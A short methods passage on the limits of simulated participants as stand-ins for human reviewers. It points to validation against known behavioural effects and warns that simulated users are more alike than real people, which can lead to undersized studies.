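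A researcher could first check whether simulated reviewers reproduce effects already found in people, such as missing a larger share of positive cases when those cases are rare. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests simulated participants this way against published behavioural experiments, one hypothesis at a time.

Simulated reviewers are particularly risky for choosing a sample size. The simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* were more alike than real people, so a pilot with simulated reviewers would probably underestimate how much analysts differ, leaving the study with too few analysts.
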